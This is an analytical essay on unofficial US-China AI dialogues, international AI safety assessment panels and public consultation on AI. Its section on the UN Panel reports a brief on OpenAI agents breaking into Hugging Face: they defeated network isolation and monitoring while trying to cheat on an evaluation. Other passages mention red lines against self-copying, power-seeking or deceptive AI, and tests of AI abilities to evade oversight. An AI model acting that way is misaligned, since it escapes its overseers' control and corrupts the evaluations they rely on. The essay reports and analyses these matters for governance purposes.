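### Transfer, and why it is hard to measure

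The conflict-resolution literature calls this passage of ideas transfer. Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist who ran workshops for Israelis and Palestinians, thought a workshop should change how its participants saw the conflict and carry those changes into political debate and decisions in their own societies. Ronald Fisher's definition of transfer covers both changed attitudes and concrete products, such as a framework for negotiation. Esra Çuhadar later compared transfer from Israeli-Palestinian talks about water with transfer from talks about Jerusalem.

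The two jobs Kelman describes can conflict. Participants who come to understand the other side well may lose the trust of their own side, and with it their influence at home.

Transfer is hard to measure because the privacy that makes a meeting useful also hides evidence of its influence. A government that wanted to be able to disown a meeting will seldom credit it afterwards. The participants know most about its influence, but they have reason to exaggerate it. Good ideas also tend to have several sources, which makes it hard to attribute a policy to one meeting.

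A participant in the Thai meeting told DefenseScoop that without Track II talks, AI probably would not have been on the agenda when Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2023, because officials had to become comfortable with the subject before recommending it to their leaders. That is plausible, but the two leaders also had other reasons to discuss AI. ChatGPT had been out for a year, and both countries had just signed a declaration on AI risks at a summit in Britain.

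The second claim concerns nuclear weapons. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published in spring 2024, American and Chinese experts had developed a common understanding that humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle that November. This sequence is consistent with the idea passing from the experts to the two governments, but the US had already adopted the principle as its own policy in 2022. The experts could therefore have added at most some assurance that Beijing would accept it too. That would have been valuable, but outsiders can't tell whether it played any part.

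### Pugwash and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The best historical evidence comes from the Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met in 1957. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers, treats them as the closest precedent for scientists' meetings on AI. It cites the historian Paul Rubinson's view that Pugwash contributed to the Limited Test Ban Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

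The ABM Treaty was based on the counterintuitive idea that limiting missile defences can slow the race in offensive weapons. If one side could stop most of a retaliatory strike, it might be tempted to strike first, and the other side would build more missiles to be sure that some got through. Two American scientists, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, brought a paper on the subject to a Pugwash conference in India in 1964. Soviet leaders took longer to persuade. When the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the argument to Premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967, Kosygin rejected it. Five years later the two countries signed the treaty, which restricted each of them to two defensive sites.

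Emanuel Adler, a political scientist, argued in 1992 that American strategists and scientists had developed the theory of arms control, persuaded their own government, and then spread it to Soviet counterparts, partly through meetings like these. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which focused on the Soviet side, argued that scientists with access to the leadership passed on arguments from their foreign contacts, and that the structure of the state affected how much influence those arguments had. Few people had access to Soviet leaders, but a leader who was persuaded could act quickly.

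Soviet leaders might have preferred a treaty even without Pugwash. Missile defence was expensive and worked badly, and after the US Senate narrowly approved an American system in 1969, Moscow faced a defensive race against a richer country with better electronics. McNamara's conversation with Kosygin also complicates the Pugwash account, because it conveyed the same idea through an official channel.

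These pressures explain the timing better than Pugwash does, because the argument was available for years before Moscow acted on it. Pugwash probably still played a smaller role, since its scientists had given Soviet colleagues a reason to see a limit on defences as good for their own security, and several years to get used to the idea. But there might have been a treaty without it.

The Pugwash conferences also seem to have lost credibility in the United States, Guest and colleagues report, because they took a lot of money from Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist whom many Americans thought biased towards communism. President Johnson's administration kept its distance for fear of political attack. Other groups avoided Pugwash because they found it too anti-communist. Soviet participants were closer to their government than the Americans were to theirs, which probably helped ideas from the conferences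 reach the Soviet government but made it harder to know whether a Soviet physicist was giving his own opinion. Guest and colleagues expect the same imbalance with Chinese participants in AI dialogues.

### Brookings and Tsinghua

The best-documented Track II dialogue on AI between the United States and China began in October 2019. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, runs it with the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. CISS counts 14 rounds so far. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation paid for at least the first five years. According to Brookings, the two teams met in neutral countries, although their ninth meeting, in February 2024, was in Munich, and Germany is a NATO member.

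Much of the work has been on terminology. At Munich the teams compared terms such as "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". They set out how each government's own agencies define these terms so that readers could see the differences, rather than writing shared definitions that might have been too vague to use. According to Tsinghua, each side has now published three reports on terminology.

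Participants in the Thai meeting had found the same problem in their own series of talks. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, told DefenseScoop that the two sides talked past each other about lethal autonomous weapons until they wrote down their definitions. In one role-play exercise, an imaginary country's weapon killed another country's pilot, and the government that owned the weapon blamed the algorithm. The participants quickly saw that nobody would believe this explanation, even if it was true, unless that government had already done a great deal of work on safety standards. They then drafted guidelines for testing weapons and investigating accidents, since neither side was likely to let the other's investigators in.

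By 2026 the Brookings and Tsinghua teams were also discussing what terrorists and criminals might do with AI. Members of both delegations wrote Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, and in March the Chinese side published a separate report, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (on the misuse of AI by non-state actors) (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). That report includes one essay on differences in how the risk is perceived and another on whether China and the United States can contain it.

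In July 2026, Edelman described the context of the dialogue as "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". Neither government trusts the other on AI, but both fear that it could lead them into an accidental conflict. Ryan Hass, a former US official who also takes part, called the dialogue's progress "very jagged". Some meetings seemed to achieve nothing, then a later one would make considerable progress. This may be an accurate description of slow work, but it also makes failure hard to recognise, because a failing dialogue would have the same run of empty meetings.

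### The scientists' statements

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior AI scientists, who publish what they agree on. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, attended the Shanghai meeting.

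The first statement called for coordinated global action on AI risks. The Beijing statement was more specific and proposed "red lines" against building AI that can copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, deceive its makers, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own.

The scientists turned to enforcement at Venice. Their statement, as reproduced in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, would require developers to show their own country's authorities that a system will not cross the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also called for emergency preparedness and for research on ways to verify safety claims independently. The Shanghai statement dealt with misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend.

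A joint statement signed by scientists from both countries is evidence that concern about extreme risks isn't only Western. Guest and colleagues argue that developers in each country may skip precautions because they assume the other side will too, and a joint statement weakens that assumption. It doesn't commit any developer, though, and how useful a red line is depends on the test for whether a system has crossed it. For example, "deceive" can mean anything from giving a wrong answer in a chat to hiding abilities from examiners.

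Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat writing in September 2026, cites a count by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, of 12 Track II dialogues on AI between China and the West, though these may not all be separate channels. Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* describes four meetings in 2024 and 2025 with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Geneva mediation organisation. In February 2026, CISS met both the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue and Brookings in Munich to discuss much the same subject. If a few Chinese institutions host most of the dialogues, Western groups may be hearing from the same people several times.

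### Looking for topics in the documents

Organisers also have to choose topics. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in documents each country had written for its own audience. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the reports developers publish with new models. They left out international declarations, which governments write for foreign audiences.

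Researchers fluent in both languages then went through the documents line by line and tagged 430 passages by the risk or governance method they discussed. Two of them rated the overlap on each topic. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" that there was some shared understanding with important differences, and "weak" that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases. They settled disagreements by discussion but did not calculate how often they had initially disagreed, so readers can't judge how stable the ratings are.

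| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users not knowing how a system works; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; convening stakeholders |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; unexplainable decisions; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking; evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on chips and data; liability; pilot schemes |

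The topics with moderate overlap are the most interesting. China and the United States both worry about AI and chemical weapons, but a Chinese state-linked institute tested models for hazardous chemicals as a matter of "content security", the same category as gambling and pornography. Its test was whether a model produces forbidden text, while the test in the American documents was whether a model makes a weapon easier to build than it would be with the internet alone, so a model could pass one and fail the other. On outside audits, American companies had promised independent testing, while a white paper from the Chinese company Alibaba suggested a neutral third party for firms that couldn't do the work themselves.

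Siddiqui and colleagues recommend different forums for different topics. Governments should discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and how to keep advanced models from terrorists. Standards bodies could discuss the reliability of commercial products, and industry groups could discuss watermarking. Track II dialogues could compare experience with registering models, or with rules that apply above a certain amount of computing power. Scientists' meetings such as IDAIS could discuss using AI to test other AI. Siddiqui's employer, the Safe AI Forum, organises IDAIS, so Siddiqui has a stake in that last recommendation.

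The study is out of date in one important respect. Of its 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from a Biden executive order that his successor has since revoked. The study also acknowledges that common ground doesn't show where dialogue would be most valuable. Two governments that already agree that AI should be reliable may have little to say to each other about it. They might learn more from discussing why one tests AI for forbidden words and the other tests it for weapons risks.

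### What can go wrong

The most obvious hazard is that people who build AI will explain to a rival how to build it better. Guest and colleagues warn that companies may then stop sending staff to the dialogues, that the most advanced systems may arrive sooner and leave less time for precautions, and that more groups, including reckless ones, may learn to build them. They also caution against exaggerating the danger, because researchers can already publish ideas they want to share. That argument is weaker for work a company keeps secret, which is what a rival would most like to hear about.

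Sharing safety research with a rival state can also help it build dangerous capabilities. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, points out that learning how to test a model for a dangerous ability can come close to learning how to create it. His rule of thumb is to compare a technique's effects on safety and capability. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, the United States should want even its adversaries to use it. However, nobody can put such numbers on a technique in advance. He suggests discussing general approaches when the details look too risky to share, and keeping Track II dialogue for less sensitive matters.

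IAPS, the think tank where two of the three people who wrote the organisers' guide worked, has also listed topics that it considers useful to discuss and unlikely to lead to leaks.

| Area | Topics judged safe to discuss |
|---|---|
| Developers | Lessons from risk assessments, outside audits and attempts to break models; companies' overall safety policies |
| National rules | Lessons from regulation; which risks a country can handle alone |
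| International rules | Which risks need joint action; new institutions or agreements; red lines |
| Preventing spread | Publication norms; joint controls; sharing benefits with other countries without spreading dangerous systems |
| Risks in detail | How accidents or misuse could become catastrophes; recent research on risks |
| Safety methods | Keeping several AI systems safe when they interact; stopping systems from seeking influence; spotting abnormal behaviour |
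| Testing | How to govern tests; technical details of tests for abilities that would help an AI evade oversight |

The last row allows technical detail only about tests of an AI's ability to evade human control. Those details mostly help the people trying to keep control, whereas a detailed test of an AI's ability to design a pathogen could help someone who wants to make one.

Talk of danger can also make AI sound attractive. A participant who hears that future systems could overwhelm a country's defences may go home and urge his government to build one first. Guest and colleagues say they have repeatedly seen people react this way, at least for a while. They advise facilitators to keep to accidents that could hurt everyone and to spend little time on military uses. The Brookings and Thai groups reasonably ignored that advice, because they had come to discuss military accidents.

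The meetings can also be for show. Kimmel writes that governments on both sides may want talks without action because talks give them something to announce, make them look responsible, or delay binding rules. He is describing official talks, but a government could use a well-publicised Track II meeting in the same way. Critics at home can also accuse participants of helping an adversary or conducting foreign policy without permission.

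Foreign-policy specialists in these dialogues can't easily judge technical claims without engineers there to help. Governments have a similar problem. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both countries the people who know how to test models often lack authority, while those with authority can't evaluate the most advanced models. Guest and colleagues want mainly technical participants, but to limit leaks they suggest leaving out those who work on the most powerful systems unless the dialogue particularly needs them.

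Their other advice to organisers is mostly practical. They should:

- find funders with no reputation for being soft or hard on either country, so as to avoid Pugwash's trouble with Eaton;
- meet somewhere like Singapore or Switzerland, and leave time for meals and excursions;
- invite people from third countries, so the meeting looks less like a duel, while remembering that many leading experts outside the two countries come from US allies;
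- tell participants not to share technical details that would help build stronger systems, and choose people likely to obey;
- apply the Chatham House Rule to what is said, and consider naming only some of those who came;
- make clear how little influence some participants have, so that nobody feels betrayed when a participant's employer does the opposite of what she recommended.

When a discussion gets stuck, a smaller group may do better. The guide cites the Track II practitioner Peter Jones, who suggests that Indian and Pakistani submariners might get past a deadlock because they have more in common with each other than with the other participants. Jones once faced two groups who each thought their own side's politics was chaotic and the other's orderly. Each was therefore waiting for the other to move first, and pointing this out broke the deadlock.

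The advice is sensible but largely untested. Guest and colleagues drew on the Pugwash conferences, a 1975 conference on genetic engineering and a recent series of workshops on AI ethics. They also relied on their own judgement and on handbooks written mainly for people trying to end violent conflicts. They admit that they have limited experience of AI safety dialogues.

### Do the talks change anything?

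Sceptics say that unofficial talks change nothing, and the official meeting of May 2024 is good evidence for their view. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) credits the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue with helping to lay the groundwork for that meeting. Yet Hass, who took part in the dialogue, called the meeting "shambolic" and said the two delegations arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Nearly five years of unofficial talks had not prevented this. Either the experts never settled what the officials most needed, or the officials didn't use what the experts had settled.

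IDAIS has a similar problem. Its scientists have warned since 2023 about AI escaping human control, but Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after the World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that Chinese regulators were still focused on politically sensitive content. It judged that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to get far and that proposals about criminals and terrorists misusing AI had better prospects. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams ended up focusing on such misuse, but they may have followed their governments' interests rather than changed them.

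Kimmel asked two groups to rate 12 topics for official talks by how feasible progress was and how much it would matter. One group was seven former US officials who had negotiated with China, and the other was six people involved in Track II or AI safety work. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk and using AI to repair flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly everything. Its members may know something about their Chinese counterparts that the negotiators don't, or they may be too optimistic because they have spent so much time with people who enjoy dialogue. The 13 participants were all acquaintances or referrals of one former diplomat, so their ratings can't show which explanation is right.

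Even so, "nothing" is too strong, because the participants learned that they had been using the same words for different weapons. Such a misunderstanding could matter a great deal after an accident. Sheehan argues that Americans needn't believe Chinese experts who say they take a risk very seriously, but that a few hours of questions will usually show whether those experts have thought about it. A government can learn something from this about what the other side is able to do, though much less about what it will do.

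These dialogues also do fairly little harm if they turn out not to work. Drawn-out official negotiations can delay a new rule, but ministries can keep working while professors meet in Munich. The risk stays low as long as participants don't disclose secrets and governments don't cite the meetings as a substitute for action. So far, only participants and sympathetic observers support the stronger claim that Track II talks produced a particular agreement on AI. Organisers could make such claims easier to check by depositing dated notes of each proposal in an archive, to be opened in about twenty years. Without papers like the conference papers and letters that historians of Pugwash used, future historians will have only participants' recollections.

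## Expert panels that assess the evidence

Historians will find expert panels easier to study than Track II meetings, because panels are set up to publish their findings. Track II participants explore what the parties might agree to do, so they need to know what each government could accept. Panel members try to establish what the evidence shows, and governments' preferences ought not to affect their answer. For example, a panel might assess how fast AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) are improving, while a Track II meeting might discuss whether the United States and China should warn each other when an agent gets out of its test environment.

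Some scientists take part in both expert dialogues and assessments of the evidence. Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who attended the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai, are also senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, an assessment that came out of the 2023 summit in Britain. IDAIS calls for red lines, while the Safety Report makes no policy recommendations. This overlap is not improper, but a government that dislikes the red lines may question how neutral the same people are about the evidence.

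### When experts influence states

In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas used the term "epistemic community" for a kind of expert group that can change what a state does: a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Economists as a whole share methods but not policy aims, so they don't qualify. Interest groups share aims, but Haas expected an epistemic community to give up a campaign if a study contradicted it, which interest groups seldom do.

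Haas thought such a group would have influence under three conditions. Leaders have to be unsure which policy would serve their own interests, often after a shock. The experts have to agree, and they have to work in government as officials or regular advisers. In earlier work on pollution in the Mediterranean, Haas had found that governments took stronger measures where ecologists and marine scientists had gained posts in the national administration. Adler's argument about American arms controllers, published in the same journal issue as Haas's article, follows the same pattern.

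AI easily meets the condition about uncertainty, and its experts now have regular access to many governments. The condition it meets least well is agreement among experts. Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* reports that the interim Safety Report of 2024 set out conflicting opinions on the likelihood of extreme risks such as mass unemployment and AI-enabled terrorism. Under Haas's theory, AI experts should therefore have more influence on narrow questions where they agree, such as the weaknesses of current safety tests, than on whether governments should slow AI down.

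Some of these experts do share a policy aim. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a group led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) proposed a global system centred on the United Nations. Zeng Yi is also China's nominee to advise the Safety Report.

Haas's critics can reply that governments choose experts who already say what suits them, so the experts seem influential when they are only repeating the government's own preference. To rule this out, a researcher needs a case in which a government changed course after listening to experts it had not chosen for their views. There is no clear example yet in AI.

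### The International AI Safety Report

After the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the report. The UK government (2025) has agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries find a long-term host for it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

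Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the Chair appoints the writers and senior advisers, and governments nominate the members of a separate Expert Advisory Panel. The panel meets at least twice during the work on each report and comments on drafts. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member for the latest edition.

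Many of the nominees are officials. The UK government's notice *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists the nominees as of July 2025, including France's national coordinator for AI, a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce, and professors from Brazil, Chile and India. Japan nominated the chief technology officer of Sony. The 2026 report's list of countries omits the United States, although many of the report's writers work at American universities.

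Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how the team of more than 30 writers handled comments. Outside specialists read early drafts. The Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and people from companies and civil society then read a combined draft. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so developers commented on an assessment of the risks of their own products. The writers considered the comments and used them "where appropriate". The published rules don't require them to publish the comments or explain why they rejected any.

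The Chair makes the final decisions on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording, but he and the secretariat first try to bring the advisory panel to a consensus. Members who still disagree with the near-final text can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. France's coordinator could therefore get a footnote objecting to a sentence, but he couldn't remove it from the report. These rules date from the first report and were still on the UK government's website in July 2025, when the second was in preparation.

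The report must also describe disagreement among experts in general. In 2026, it did this most clearly in its chapter on what AI might be able to do by 2030, which uses four scenarios from the OECD.

| Progress | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Quickly do some tasks that take people hours, but need a lot of help and checking | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
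| Slows | Useful assistants that can work on a computer and run limited errands | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Continues | Expert collaborators that finish many professional tasks that take people a month | Computer chips, which doubled in power about every two years |
| Accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive work and pursue broad goals on their own | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

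Bengio and his team call all four scenarios plausible and find little expert consensus on which is most likely. This is more honest than a single forecast would have been, but it is hard to use because the scenarios come without probabilities. A finance minister who hears that AI might stall or might replace most office workers will want to know how much to spend on preparing for each. The report sensibly recommends contingency plans for several scenarios, but the minister still has to decide how much weight to give each.

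The review process also missed a discrepancy. The chapter's summary says that the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, but the main text gives roughly 3,000-fold. Fivefold annual growth would produce the smaller figure in three years and the larger one in about five, so the two figures probably start from different dates.

### The UN Panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms and publish an annual report, with shorter briefs in between. They review existing research, and their reports are supposed to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The Panel presents its findings to governments at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI.

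Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that there were more than 2,600 candidates. Two UN agencies and the UN's digital office reviewed them, Guterres recommended 40, and the General Assembly voted on the list on 12 February 2026. The United Nations recorded 117 votes in favour, two against (Paraguay and the United States) and two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine), so about 70 member states did not vote. The United States had asked for the recorded vote, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, and the debate included an objection that the Panel's mandate went too far.

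The members come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two each, and eight members are from Africa. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair the panel. Each member has promised not to take instructions from any government. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, an American philanthropy, contributed money or other support.

By early October 2026 the Panel had published a preliminary report and one brief. The preliminary report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) came out on 1 July, within four months of when the members first met. By then they had met in person for three days and online more than 60 times. The report has a wider scope than Bengio's, which in 2026 dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment to focus on risks from the most advanced systems. One of the UN report's examples concerns Tigrinya,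 a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Translation software turned "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into a sentence about intravenous insecticides.

The Panel lists the areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions, including the effects of AI on jobs, whether AI makes whole economies more productive, and whether existing rules on AI work. It gives less detail about disagreement among its own members. The report represents "a broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. The agreement is also described as broad "but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous", but the disclaimer doesn't identify which findings any member rejected.

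The members also came close to prescribing policy. The report says AI companies, governments and scientists need more sustained discussions, and calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for hosting them. They may be right, but a panel that the UN created is poorly placed to suggest it.

The brief, published on 21 September, covered the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* reports that the brief found several layers of protection had failed at once, including network isolation and monitoring. The brief concluded that the agents had been trying to cheat on an evaluation, a goal nobody had given them. A single incident can show that such failures are possible outside a laboratory, but not how often they are likely to happen.

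On the same day, 22 countries declared that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Diplomats had presumably negotiated most of the declaration before the scientists' brief appeared, so the brief probably had little influence on it.

### Approval line by line

UK AISI, the government institute that provides the Safety Report's secretariat, said in 2024 that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had inspired the report. Neither AI assessment copies the IPCC's most distinctive procedure. Scientists write the IPCC's long reports, but government delegates approve each summary for policymakers line by line. Delegates and authors go through the text together, often for a week or more. A sentence passes only when no government objects, and the authors can refuse a change that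 would misstate the science.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the writers | The Chair | The Secretary-General recommends, the General Assembly appoints | An elected bureau of scientists, mostly from government nominations |
| Governments' part in the text | Their nominees comment | None | They approve the summary line by line |
| Last word | The Chair | The Panel's members | Governments, with the authors' consent |
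| Speed | About a year per edition | Under four months for the first report | Several years per cycle |

Once governments have approved a report's wording, their delegates will find it awkward to dispute it in later negotiations. In 2021 governments, including those of major oil exporters, approved the statement that human influence has unequivocally warmed the planet, which gives it more diplomatic weight than the same words from a panel of professors. Governments do not approve the text of the AI Safety Report, so a country that dislikes it can correctly say that it never agreed to it.

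The most obvious drawback is how long panels take. The IPCC's sixth cycle of reports ran from 2015 to 2023. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling about every seven months, while the UN report in July cited a range of four to seven months. At those rates, agents could complete tasks 11 to 64 times longer after two years, so a panel that spent two years drafting and approving a summary would describe obsolete systems. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended publishing reports every six months and special reports on urgent topics, and releasing preliminary drafts as soon as a working group had approved them. The September brief came closer to this schedule than to the IPCC's.

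Governments can also weaken a text when they approve it. At a 2014 session in Berlin, they cut material from an IPCC summary that grouped countries' emissions by income, because the groupings might have affected who had to pay for reductions. Robert Stavins, a lead author, complained that the result was a summary by policymakers rather than for them. The material stayed in the long report, which far fewer people read. Governments would probably have similar fights over which countries' AI models are the most dangerous and how much of the world's computing power each country controls. The UN report says that the United States has 75 percent of the power of the leading AI supercomputers and China 15 percent, a sentence that either government might have wanted to change.

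For AI, it is probably better to leave the assessment to scientists and have governments negotiate afterwards over how to respond. The drawback is that some governments, including the two that voted against the UN Panel, will feel free to ignore the assessment.

### What a consensus can hide

Critics say consensus reports leave out the worst outcomes because members keep the findings that everybody accepts, and experts seldom agree about rare disasters. The standard example is the IPCC's 2007 report, which projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. This range excluded possible faster ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica because scientists couldn't agree on how to model it. The summary mentioned the exclusion, but a hurried reader could easily have taken 59 centimetres for the worst case. In *The Limits of Consensus*, published that year, Michael Oppenheimer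 and colleagues objected that the search for agreement had led the panel to play down the uncertainty.

In 2021 the IPCC's summary said, with low confidence, that a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high. Governments approved this too, so a summary approved line by line can still include extreme outcomes if the authors put them in.

One source for the higher figure was structured expert elicitation, a method for collecting judgements when data are scarce. A typical exercise starts with a precise question whose answer can eventually be checked. Each expert privately gives a low, a middle and a high estimate. The organisers then circulate the estimates and reasons without names, the experts discuss them, and each revises in private so that nobody has to defer to the most senior person. The organisers publish the spread of answers as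 well as the average. In a version developed by Roger Cooke, experts also answer test questions to which the organisers already know the answers, and those whose ranges repeatedly miss the correct answers get less weight.

The spread of estimates matters because very different panels can have the same median. Suppose nine experts estimate the chance that AI will cause a certain kind of disaster. On one panel, all nine say 20 percent. On another, four say 1 percent, one says 20 percent and four say 70 percent. Both medians are 20 percent, but the divided panel's average is about 34 percent. If a precaution costs a quarter of the damage it would prevent, it is worth buying if the chance of disaster is 34 percent but not if it is 20 percent. A report that gave only the median would hide both the disagreement and the case for the precaution.

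The 2026 Safety Report, for example, describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI research would speed up enough to fit six years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into two. The median estimate was 20 percent among specialists in AI forecasting and 8 percent among "superforecasters", generalists with good records on other questions. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18 percent for a world in which AI already does better than human researchers on month-long projects, which makes that level of performance a useful sign to watch for. The report gives only medians in this passage, so readers can't tell whether either group was divided like the second panel of nine.

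Formally elicited estimates are still guesses. Cooke's test questions work best when they resemble the question being assessed, and nothing in the past closely resembles an AI system that escapes human control. A precise percentage can also look better supported than it is. Even so, readers can see from the estimates that experts disagree, and can later check whose were closer.

### Who chooses the experts

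The pilot study also supports the objection that whoever picks the experts determines the answer. The two groups received the same question, but one group's median was two and a half times the other's. A panel of AI specialists would have reported a much more alarming figure than a panel of generalists, even if both answered honestly. The gap may exist because the specialists know more about AI, or because people who expect AI to change everything are more likely to specialise in it.

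Overlapping membership makes this worse. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel. Teresa Ludermir, Bernhard Schölkopf and Balaraman Ravindran are all members of the Panel; Ludermir and Schölkopf are also senior advisers to the Safety Report, and Ravindran was India's nominee to its advisory body. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent ones. Mandates also influence what panels conclude. The UN Panel's mandate doesn't allow it to assess autonomous weapons, even if it recruits many experts on them.

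Bengio's team includes people who disagree. Tom Davidson, one of the writers, has argued that AI could dramatically speed up its own development. Another, Sayash Kapoor, thinks AI will spread slowly, like earlier technologies. Their presence makes a one-sided report less likely, but the Chair still decides the wording. The UN Panel has no single editor, and its selection was more open, with over 60 candidates for each seat. However, the public can't see why the other 2,560 or so were not chosen.

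A panel could go further by asking opposing camps the same questions and publishing their estimates separately, as the pilot study did. The choice of experts would still affect each figure, but readers could see by how much. Organisers of elicitations often publish the experts' names and estimates without showing who gave which estimate, so that nobody has to defend a number to an employer. Like the Chatham House Rule, this protects candour, but it also lets outsiders see who took part and ask who was left out.

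## Public processes: open consultations and citizens' panels

An expert panel can estimate how likely an AI disaster is, but governments have to ask the public how much risk it is willing to accept. An open consultation gathers arguments and objections from anyone who chooses to respond, while a citizens' panel shows what a cross-section of the public thinks after studying the issue.

Suppose a city wants AI to help decide which families its social workers visit first. In an open consultation, a lawyer might point out that the plan breaks a privacy law, and her letter would be useful even if nobody else had noticed. But if 80 percent of the letters oppose the plan, the city still doesn't know what its residents think, because most of them didn't write. A panel of 50 residents drawn by lot could tell the city whether people accept the plan once they have questioned social workers and affected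 families, though it could easily miss the privacy law.

### Arnstein's ladder

People can take part in an open consultation or a citizens' panel without affecting the decision. Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban programmes that were supposed to involve poor residents, complained in 1969 that cities often held meetings without sharing power. She ranked participation on a ladder of eight rungs. The lowest two (manipulation and therapy) are non-participation, because the organisers only want to win people over or cure them of their attitudes. She called the next three (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism, because people may speak and be heard but nobody has to act on what they say. Citizens get a real share of the decision only on the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control).

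An ordinary consultation is on the fourth rung of the ladder. A panel whose advice a minister may ignore is probably on the fifth, however well its organisers run it. Fung was right that an advisory role is sometimes appropriate, since few people would want 50 residents drawn by lot to decide whether an AI model is secure. The ladder is still useful for checking whether organisers promised more influence than they gave.

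In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) assessed three governments' consultations about AI using a five-step scale from the practitioners' association IAP2. The scale runs from "inform" to "empower" and pairs each step with a promise to the public. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 (on AI models that anyone can download) and Colombia 73. They concluded that none of the governments had set up a feedback loop with the people who responded.

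They also object that less than 1 percent of each population took part. This complaint is weaker, because hardly any consultation reaches 1 percent, and ten times as many letters from the same kinds of people would add little. Who responded matters more. Individuals sent 74 percent of the American comments and 36 percent of the published Australian ones, while academics sent 57.5 percent of the Colombian ones. Australia's industry department also held roundtables and an online town hall, with a combined attendance of 549, but it didn't release the participants' details. Outsiders therefore can't tell who was heard in a large part of a supposedly public process.

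### The AI Action Plan

In January 2025 President Trump ordered his staff to write an AI Action Plan within 180 days, and in February the White House asked for public comment by 15 March. NITRD, the federal office that helped run the consultation, has posted 10,068 responses. The White House (2025) said the volume reflected "the deep interest Americans have in the future of AI".

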